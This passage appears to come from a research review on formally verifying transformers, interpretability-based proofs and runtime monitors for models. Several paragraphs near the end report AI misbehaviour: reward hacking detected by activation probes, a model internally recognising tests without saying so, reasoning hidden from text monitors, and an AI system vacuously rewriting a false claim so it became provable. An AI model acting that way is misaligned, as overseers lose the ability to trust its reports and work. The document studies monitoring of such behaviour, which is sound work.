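The head then applies a function called softmax, which turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three tokens:

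| Token | Possible weight |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 to 0.4 |

A verifier that uses only these intervals cannot prove that A always gets the most attention, because A and B could both have a weight of 0.5. But attention weights must add up to 1, and the lowest possible weights already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A verifier that keeps track of the total can therefore prove the claim.

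Layer normalisation causes another difficulty because it divides a state by the spread of its own values. If the set includes a state whose values are all nearly equal, the divisor may be close to zero and the bounds can become enormous. Zhang and colleagues keep the bounds finite by using the fact that, in a state with d values, no normalised value can exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is about 28 for GPT-2. The bounds may still be too wide to use.

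Several groups are trying to tighten these bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax exactly, and *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts abstract interpretation to transformers. Zhang and colleagues use a more expressive kind of zonotope that can represent products exactly and records that the attention weights sum to 1.

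The test was whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same when every number in the input vectors can change slightly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method certified that it does. The last column gives the percentage in which a search found no counterexample, so no sound method should certify a higher percentage.

| Model and layer | New method | Intervals | CROWN | No counterexample found |
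|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% |

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the new method certifies almost everything that could be true. In the second layer, it certifies 30 percentage points less than could be true, and the model has ten more layers after that. In GPT-2 medium the gap is 50 points, even though the permitted changes were half as large, and each case took about 45 minutes.

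### How large a language model can anyone certify?

Zhang and colleagues also tried to certify the final output of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. For each of 50 inputs, they tried to prove that the most probable next token would stay the same under small changes. They certified that it would stay ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 inputs, but ahead of the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for only 20. They knew of no earlier verification of a complete language model of this size.

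However, Zhang and colleagues fully prove only their first-layer results. To reach later layers, they approximate all the earlier layers by a linear function and add an allowance for the error. Their formula for a safe allowance is too loose to be useful, so in practice they estimate the error from samples and, for GPT-2, double it. A sample can miss the worst case, and doubling the estimate does not rule this out, although they call all their results sound. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and permitted change and found none, which is good evidence, but of the kind that testing provides.

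The permitted changes were also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, they cover only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance from a token to its nearest replacement, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt of the same length. Such a certificate shows that the answer is stable around one prompt, but a claim about a function vector has to cover many prompts.

Larger regions are possible in smaller models. For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues built a region that contained five paraphrases of a sentence and was up to 3,500 times as wide. In 43 to 57 per cent of cases, they could certify which token received the most attention from one head in the first layer. These certificates cover real changes of wording, but only for one step of the model's computation.

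The largest language model with any certified component appears to be Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff used zonotopes to bound how much parts of a model differ from the simpler networks researchers use to interpret them. They did most of this work on GPT-2, but also report results for four larger models, including Gemma 2 2B. The bounds apply to one layer at a time, not to the model's answers.

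They are also conditional in the way described above. Ladner and Althoff wanted to cover every version of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms, but they could not carry such a set through the whole model. Instead, they recorded the states that some of these sentences produced at each layer and verified the region those states span. A sentence they did not run could produce a state outside that region.

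They propose to close this gap by verifying the model one block at a time. Each block (attention and an MLP) would have a box of permitted inputs. If every possible output of one block lies in the next block's box, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole model, much as an analyser combines summaries of procedures. They choose boxes because it is easy to check whether one box contains another. More precise descriptions often make this check slow, and *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* notes that none of the usual ones is at once precise, fast to compute with and easy to compare.

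The plan doesn't work yet. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, the box that Ladner and Althoff could verify was about five times too small to contain the previous block's possible outputs. Enlarging one box also widens the range of that block's outputs, so the next box may have to grow too. They suggest retraining some blocks to keep their outputs within tighter bounds.

Better verifiers would not help where the claim is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's next-token prediction changed 21 per cent of the time. The month vectors described earlier were also often wrong, so no sound verifier could prove that they always work.

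### When "proved" is wrong

Verifiers use rounded arithmetic, so a proof that is correct on paper can fail in software. Suppose the true minimum of a margin is slightly below zero, but rounding errors push the computed lower bound slightly above zero. The verifier will then report a proof of a false claim. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this error but makes the verifier slower.

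Tools differ in how fully they account for rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of PyRAT as sound under floating-point arithmetic. The 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, but PyRAT also uses GPUs to handle larger networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* avoids rounding by using exact fractions, but only for a simplified model and a finite list of prompts.

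A verifier can also be wrong because the solver it uses is wrong. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier Marabou gave unsound results on the vision transformers. Marabou had passed the problem to a commercial optimiser, Gurobi, which returned a result of no counterexample in cases where the organisers expected one. These networks contain softmax and products of variables, the same operations that make attention difficult to verify.

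Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the organisers would count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They still gave full points for a counterexample if the network's output missed the unacceptable region by no more than 0.0001, but they didn't use it to penalise another tool's proof.

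Most problems in the competition have no known answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developers describe these verdicts as unsound, but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. SobolBox had only two wrong or unsupported answers in the main competition.

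On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method, but the benchmark cannot confirm this because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers.

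SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, which standard searches rarely find. A tool that treats a failed search as a proof will give wrong answers. The 2026 version, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 problems.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
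| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it left those problems unanswered, as a sound tool should when it fails to find one. Even a perfect result would test only the verifier, and these networks contain no attention. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A user would then have to trust only the checker, not the thousands of lines of code that found the proof.

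## Has any internal mechanism been proved to do what researchers say it does?

Researchers have proved what parts of some small networks do, although the proofs differ in how much they establish about the mechanism itself. Such proofs might save work in verification. A verifier works through a network's arithmetic without using any knowledge of what its parts are for, whereas a program analyser can often prove a summary of a procedure and then use that summary without looking inside the procedure again.

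### Circuits that match throughout a region

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim accounts for some behaviour. To test this claim, they usually replace the activations outside the circuit with fixed values, such as zeros or averages, and check that the output hardly changes. They test only a sample of inputs, so the circuit could still fail on others.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a claim that a verifier can check. Let G(z) be the network's output on input z, and let C(z; a) be the circuit's output when the activations outside it have the fixed values a. The claim is:

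for every z in Z, ‖C(z; a) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

Z consists of small regions around some sample inputs, and δ is the largest difference allowed. Verifiers normally analyse one network, but this claim compares two. The researchers therefore copy the circuit and feed the same input to the copy and the full network. The two form one larger network with two sets of outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that these never differ by more than δ.

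Zeros and averages are somewhat arbitrary, and a circuit might match the network only when the other activations have those particular values. A second guarantee covers all the values that they can take when the network runs on an input in Z:

for every z in Z, ‖C(x; a(z)) − G(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x is one of the sample inputs, and a(z) is the set of activations outside the circuit when the full network runs on z. To check this claim, the researchers give the circuit and the network separate inputs and connect the network's outside activations to the circuit's copy. This amounts to a guarantee about transplants for every donor input in a continuous region. However, the transplanted activations are the ones that are supposed not to matter. A guarantee about a function vector would require showing that the transplanted state has a particular effect.

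### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole network always matches itself, so these guarantees are informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues define four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrate them with a toy network that has two input bits, x and y. The network's output is the XOR of six components, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
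|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | y | x | x | x XOR y | x XOR y | y XOR y, which is 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the output is always y. Suppose a circuit counts as faithful only if it gives the right output for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | All six components, since removing 1 breaks it but removing 6 does not |
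| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3, although removing 2 and 3 together does no harm |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4, since x XOR (x XOR y) is y |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | 1 alone |

A simple search starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving it out if the circuit remains faithful. Repeating this until no single component can be removed without making the circuit unfaithful gives a locally minimal circuit. This circuit is also subset-minimal if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property called monotonicity. The toy network lacks this property, because the circuit containing only component 1 is faithful but adding component 2 makes it unfaithful.

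Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both of their guarantees ensures monotonicity under two conditions. The donor inputs must include all of Z, and any combination of partial activations from different donor runs must be one that some donor input produces. The second condition is demanding because combining parts of two natural states can easily give a state that no input produces.

Finding the smallest circuit takes more work. The researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. These sets give a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. Some circuits from the simple search were exactly at this limit, so no smaller circuit could have been faithful.

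In the toy network, component 1 is a faithful circuit, and so are components 2 and 4 together, though the two circuits share no components. A proof of faithfulness therefore shows that a circuit is enough to reproduce the output, but not that it is the only circuit that can, or what its components represent.

### What sampling missed

The experiments used image classifiers and other vision networks of the kind used in verification competitions. For each of four datasets, Hadad and colleagues found 100 circuits by sampling inputs and another 100 by calling α,β-CROWN at every step. They checked whether each circuit matched its network throughout the region. For the handwritten digits, the circuits consisted of individual neurons. For the other datasets, they consisted of convolutional filters, each of which detects one pattern across an image.

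| Dataset | Average circuit size, sampling | Average circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that matched throughout | Time, sampling | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

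All the circuits found by proof matched throughout because the method removes a component only if the verifier can certify the circuit that remains. It is more informative that most of the sampled circuits failed, although they were only slightly smaller than the proved ones. Results were similar for the second guarantee. Of the circuits found using zeros or averages, between 33 and 63 per cent still matched when the outside activations could vary. Finding circuits by proof took between 3 and 90 minutes.

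These are proofs about parts of trained networks, but they hold only for small changes around particular images. The method is also limited to networks that the verifier can already handle. Checking a circuit can be harder than checking the network alone, because the verifier must check a combined network that contains the original and a copy of the circuit.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

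Hadad and colleagues' proofs show which part of a network is enough to produce its output, but not how that part works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had a single layer with one attention head and no MLP. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore usually determines the answer, and the order of the numbers makes little difference.

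Running a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences of four numbers proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. Gross and colleagues wanted to guarantee high accuracy with much less computation. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

Each proof consists of a program, which calculates a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Researchers use their explanation of the model to design the program, but the argument does not assume that the explanation is correct. If the model works in some other way, the program returns a low number, which is a valid lower bound but an uninformative one.

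A proof can use an explanation that matches the network only approximately, because the program bounds how far the network can depart from the explanation. It counts an answer as correct only if the answer would remain correct under the largest possible departure.

### A shorter proof guarantees less

The first shortcut reduces the number of sequences to check. Take the sequence (5, 9, 40, 12). Gross and colleagues prove that the model must get this sequence right if it gets a set of simpler ones right. The simpler sequences also end in 12 and have 40 as their largest number, but they contain at most one of 5 and 9, as in (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12).

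The argument works because the head's output is a weighted average of what each number contributes, so a mixture of 5s and 9s can be no worse than the worse of the two alone. There are at most 64³, or about 260,000, combinations of largest, last and remaining number. The program can also calculate most of the quantities it needs once and reuse them for every case.

A still shorter proof uses more of the explanation. Since the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, the program can group them and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately, even if no single sequence could produce all of them at once.

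| Proof | Operations needed to check it | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and treat parts separately | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third reduces the number of operations by a much smaller factor and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the shortest guaranteed almost nothing. One that used a standard approximation for the path around the attention head guaranteed an average accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent.

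An accuracy guarantee of 95.3 per cent means that the model is proved to give the right answer on at least that share of sequences, which is weaker than a proof that it is always right. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the same approach can produce claims about every input, because the proof already bounds the worst case within each group. Those claims might be much less useful, though.

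### Noise that a proof cannot ignore

Much of the lost accuracy comes from small values in the model that have no apparent purpose. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, in which the pattern that makes the head attend more to larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks mostly random and has little effect on the model's answers.

A program can confirm this by multiplying out the matrices. That is feasible here, but larger models have MLPs between their matrices, so a program would also have to consider all the ways the neurons might respond. Gross and colleagues therefore tried to bound the noise in each matrix separately, without multiplying the matrices. They had to assume that the noise in one matrix combined with the noise in the others in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real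 error, so the accuracy guarantee was worthless.

For example, if a thousand errors are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, most of them cancel, and their total is usually between −1 and 1. A proof that doesn't use their signs must allow for a total anywhere from −10 to 10. Interval analysis of x − x misses a relationship that is easy to state, but Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation of noise in a neural network often has no short explanation.

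Gross told Filan that one possible solution is to fine-tune networks to suppress noise that has no function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a forthcoming 2025 paper by Jaburi, Gross and others on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. A harder problem is that activations that are noise for one task may be essential for another, so researchers can't simply remove them. Gross suggested rearranging such a network so that its parts interfere with one another systematically, in a way that a proof can bound.

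### When the explanation is wrong

Failed proofs can show that an explanation is incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Two earlier teams had explained the same kind of network in different ways. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and used it to develop a third explanation.

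Their program uses this explanation to construct an idealised network that follows it exactly. The idealised network treats all pairs of rearrangements symmetrically, so one run is enough to find the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer. The program then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and these differences can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer.

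Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every pair. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. The researchers found that many of these did not fit the explanation, and some, for example, lacked neurons that it requires. Among the 55 networks without such mismatches, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7 per cent.

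Wu and colleagues also tried to build a proof from one of the earlier explanations, but it guaranteed only 0 per cent accuracy for every network. The team that proposed the explanation had tested it by intervening on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the explanation could not hold, the results still seemed to support it. The interventions therefore gave only weak support for the explanation, and attempting a proof exposed a gap that the interventions had missed.

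However, a failed proof is not strong evidence that an explanation is false, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves many choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. The earlier explanation also identified real properties of the neurons, but these were not enough to prove that the network gives the right answers.

The closest task to month plus three is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons in a network trained on this task approximate an integral, a continuous sum, by adding up a limited number of values. They used this to compute a bound on the error in time proportional to the network's size. A language model that counts months forward may use a different method, and it would have to do so alongside everything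 else it computes.

### Automating compact proofs

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for a particular kind of model and task. The more recent *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce them automatically for language models. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to describe a model's activations at many layers at once, using a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

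The proof begins by assuming that the crosscoder's description is exact and then limits how wrong it could be. Let ε be the largest possible error at one layer, and K the most by which the next layer can magnify a difference between two states. The error at the next layer is then at most:

Kε + (the error from using the crosscoder to predict the effect of this layer)

Noise can compound across layers. If each layer could triple an error, four layers could multiply it by 81, not counting any new errors they introduce.

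To save work, the proof must also treat features separately instead of running every input through the model. This is accurate only if features interact little. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for on average 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron. Training crosscoders with a penalty for interactions raised this share to 80 per cent but made their description of the activations about 20 per cent less accurate.

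The penalty had a large effect in the second layer of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63 per cent of the performance of its full description, compared with 10 per cent for one trained without the penalty.

The proof gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer, but it still guarantees nothing about the model as a whole. The researchers have not worked out the interactions in attention or layer normalisation in the same detail. The crosscoder's description also became less useful in later layers, and a better proof technique would not recover the information it leaves out. Using the description in place of the MLP's real activations preserved more than 90 per cent of that MLP's contribution in the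 first layer but only 13 per cent in the last.

### Preconditions on hidden states

Some proofs about hidden layers don't require an explanation of the whole network. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced rules in which a pattern of neurons guarantees a property of the output. If h(x) is the state of a chosen layer on input x, σ is the pattern, F(x) is the output and P is the property, the rule is:

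for every input x, if h(x) matches σ, then F(x) has property P

A pattern requires some neurons to be on (above zero) and others to be off, and places no condition on the rest. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool for finding rules based on such patterns. In one example, whenever one particular neuron is on and another is off, the network ranks label 1 above label 0. The tool can also use conditions on the neurons' exact values. Researchers infer a candidate rule from the network's activations and then try to prove it with a verifier.

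Such a rule is very similar to a procedure summary, with σ as the precondition and P as the postcondition. It has an advantage over a rule about inputs because quite different inputs can lead to the same pattern. The 2019 paper notes that a rule based on whether every neuron is on or off may apply only to one input and a few others very close to it. A pattern in one hidden layer can cover many such cases. But the choice of layer matters, because a pattern very near the output may do little more than restate the answer.

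For a month vector, a rule might guarantee that "May" scores highest whenever certain neurons in a later layer are on and others are off. The software could check for this pattern during each run and, if it did not match, report "unknown" instead of giving the guarantee, which a vector alone cannot do.

As defined above, the rule covers only states that some input produces, so it may not hold for steered states. To cover them too, a verifier would have to prove that the property follows from every state that matches the pattern. In a transformer, the rule would also have to restrict the states at earlier token positions.

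### Reusing certificates

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a way to reuse part of a proof. Suppose a verifier has to show that altering any one small patch of a photograph doesn't change the label a classifier gives it. Each patch requires a separate proof, but altering different patches may produce similar states after a few layers.

The verifier first proves that every state in certain regions at a hidden layer, called templates, leads to the right label. For each patch, it then follows the possible inputs only as far as that layer. If all the resulting states lie inside a template, the proof is complete, because the verifier has already proved that those states lead to the right label. Otherwise it continues to the output as usual. The method is sound however the templates are chosen, provided that the verifier has proved each one.

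Of the methods described here, this one is the most like an analyser's reuse of a summary. A template covers every state in its region, whether or not any input produces it, so it could apply to steered states too. For the month vector, a researcher might prove a template for each correct answer at a layer after the insertion point. A new set of prompts would then need a proof only up to that layer.

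But the published method reuses templates for different changes to a single input. Different prompts may produce states that are much further apart, and templates large enough to contain them could be impossible to prove.

Reusing proofs doesn't always save time, even for image classifiers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that templates are fundamentally unsuited to some combinations of network, training method and dataset. When the set of neurons that stay stable together varies too much, the verifier spends time creating and checking templates that rarely help. The paper's tool, FastCert, detects such cases and skips the templates, which greatly reduces the slowdown but doesn't make the proofs reusable.

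### Has understanding made proofs cheaper?

Researchers have proved that an internal mechanism for finding the largest of four numbers does what they say it does. The advantage of a proof over running every input should be even greater for longer sequences. There are about 10^36 sequences of twenty numbers, far too many to run. The proof for four numbers takes 34 million operations, and this number grows only with the square of the sequence's length. A proof for twenty numbers would therefore take about 25 times as many operations, although the accuracy it guarantees might be lower.

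These figures leave out the time spent finding the explanation. Gross told Filan that he and his colleagues count the time needed to check a proof but not the time spent studying the network or training a crosscoder. Leaving that time out is reasonable if many people will rely on the proof or if it applies to many models, as theirs applied to all 151. It is less reasonable for a single function vector in one model, especially if running every prompt in the specification would be quicker.

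A function vector also provides much less understanding than these proofs need. A compact proof would need an explanation of how the later layers turn the vector into an answer and a bound on the effect of everything else in the model. None of the proofs described here concerns a function vector or a steering vector, and Ladner and Althoff's bounds for Gemma 2 2B do not establish what task a state carries.

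Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem. Gross is fairly optimistic, and said in the 2025 interview that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, however, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded his original project, describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as ultimately unworkable. ARC values compact proofs mainly as a starting point for alternatives that do not require a worst-case proof.

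## What assurance is available where proof is out of reach?

No verifier can yet handle a whole language model over a useful range of prompts, so anyone relying on a function vector has to accept something weaker than a proof about the model. The table lists four substitutes.

| Substitute | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | A limit on the failure rate, at a stated level of confidence | Prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts |
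| Runtime monitor | A warning when the model's internal state looks unusual or suspicious | Failures look different from successes inside the model |
| Check on the output | A proof that one particular output meets its specification | Someone has written the right specification |
| Average-case estimate | An estimate of the failure rate that can cover failures nobody has seen | Whatever the estimate leaves out behaves like random noise |

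### Testing on random prompts

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random from some source and the edited model answers all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, each answer is right with probability 1 − p, and the probability of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent limit is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

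| Passes with no failure | Limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

If the true failure rate were above the 8 per cent limit, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 36 trials. A single failure would raise the limit to about 12.5 per cent.

Most conditions in Christensen and colleagues' code experiments had 36 trials. Even a perfect score in one of these conditions would not strictly justify the 8 per cent figure, because the researchers chose the functions instead of drawing them at random from a larger collection. The score would establish success only on those 36 prompts.

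A researcher can get a proper random sample by writing a program that fills in a template at random. The earlier template of names, places and verbs gives 14.4 billion cases for the month task, which would take about 17 days to run in full. Running 3,000 of them would take less than a second. If all 3,000 pass, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, which still allows up to about 14 million failures among the untested cases.

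Showing that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes only 300 tests if none of them fails. Asiaee's simplest bound for causal abstraction requires far more tests for similar precision, because it must hold for any score.

The calculation is also valid only if the researcher chose the vector before seeing the test results. Suppose 20 candidate vectors each fail on 8 per cent of prompts. If the tests are independent, each vector has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 36 in a row, and there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. A researcher who reports only that vector will make it look more reliable than the others, although all 20 have the same failure rate. To avoid this, the researcher can test the chosen vector on new prompts, as Raj did, or require stronger evidence. For a search over 672 combinations of layer and strength, as in the month experiment, a standard correction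 raises the upper limit on the failure rate after 36 passes from 8 to 23 per cent.

A change in the source of prompts is harder to correct for. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than 5 percentage points more common in use than in the tests. Prompts on which the vector fails are themselves a kind of prompt, so the failure rate can rise by at most 5 points, from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent. To use this bound, someone has to know how much the source might change. The bound is useless against an adversary, because an adversary who finds one failing prompt can send it every time.

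### Watching the model's internal state

Testing usually ends before people start to use a model. A runtime monitor keeps checking during use and can warn of failures that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built monitors for image classifiers from the boxes used in interval analysis. They wanted to detect images of things the classifier had never learned, which it would otherwise assign to a known class. To build a monitor, they ran the classifier on its training images and recorded the activations at a layer near the output. For each class, they grouped the activations into clusters and drew the tightest box around each cluster. If a new image's activations fall outside all the boxes for its predicted class, the monitor replaces the prediction with "do not know".

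Monitoring with boxes takes little memory or time. A box needs two numbers per neuron, or 1,536 for a state of the size GPT-2 has at each token. On a laptop, monitoring four layers with boxes took about 2 seconds for 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Octagons took 121 seconds for a single layer, and they missed more new classes and raised more false warnings than the boxes in four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes after a preliminary study of zonotopes and polyhedra.

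When a sound program analyser raises no alarm, the program has no error of the relevant kind. Henzinger and colleagues take their boxes from program analysis, but their guarantee covers the warnings instead. If the boxes have grown so large that no further image from a known class would fall outside them, every warning is genuine. An unfamiliar image can still produce a state inside a box, so the absence of a warning proves nothing. Normally, no one can confirm from a finite set of images that the boxes have stopped growing. The researchers imitated this condition by adding the test images to the boxes, which eliminated the false warnings and often barely changed how many new classes the monitor detected.

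For the month vector, a researcher could draw boxes around the states that lead to each correct month. The researcher would have to build these boxes from steered runs, because steering produces states that no prompt does. Such a monitor would probably miss some failures. Liu and Chen's detector, which also relies on the range of each unit, did poorly when every unit stayed within its range but the combination was unusual. For the absence of a warning to be meaningful, a verifier would have to prove that every state in the box leads to the right month, as with the templates described earlier.

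Monitors for large language models usually check for signs of a particular behaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes are small classifiers that read the model's activations. Goodfire reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that the probes are efficient enough to run in real time.

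Another method translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not said so.

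This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. These results are good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but they don't establish a limit on how often the descriptions are wrong.

The case for monitors that read a model's activations is that monitors that read only its text can miss reasoning it doesn't write out. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so text monitors may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

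A task that a monitor can read from a model's activations may have no effect on what the model does, as in Cheng and Zhang's single-token experiment. A monitor that detected "three months ahead" could therefore be right about the representation while the model gave the wrong month. This matters less for a monitor of misbehaviour, which needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. But a signal that was reliable in past runs may fail after further training or on unfamiliar prompts.

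### Checking the output

When a model's task is to write a program or a proof, someone can verify the result without examining how the model produced it. Christensen and colleagues ran six unit tests on each program that their edited models wrote. An ordinary verification tool could instead try to prove that a program correctly multiplies the digits of every whole number. A successful proof would be a guarantee about the program rather than the model, so it would hold even if the edit had worked by an unintended mechanism.

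AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on compact proofs for small transformers, co-wrote it.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to find crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted each test into a formal statement covering every input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then proved that none of those inputs causes a failure. A program called Rocq checks the proofs, which total about 180 million lines, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work also found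 hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

This extends the result from the cases tried to every case, which nobody can yet do for a function vector. It was possible here because the proof was about ordinary code and the property, that the program doesn't fail, is easy to state.

Other properties are harder to state. *The proof is in the spec*, by Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the verification company Runtime Verification, describes an AI system that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the claim no longer applied to anything and became provable. In another study they cite, the proof software accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5 per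 cent had the intended meaning.

Software has a similar problem with logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A payment program that charges the wrong customer may never crash or read past the end of an array, so a proof that it does neither would not reveal the bug.

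Checking the output also doesn't make the model produce a good one. Christensen and colleagues' modifier edits, such as "double the result", succeeded in only 30 per cent of trials with Gemma-4-31B. A perfect checker would reject the other 70 per cent. Ten independent attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one correct program, but a model that misunderstands a task may fail the same way each time.

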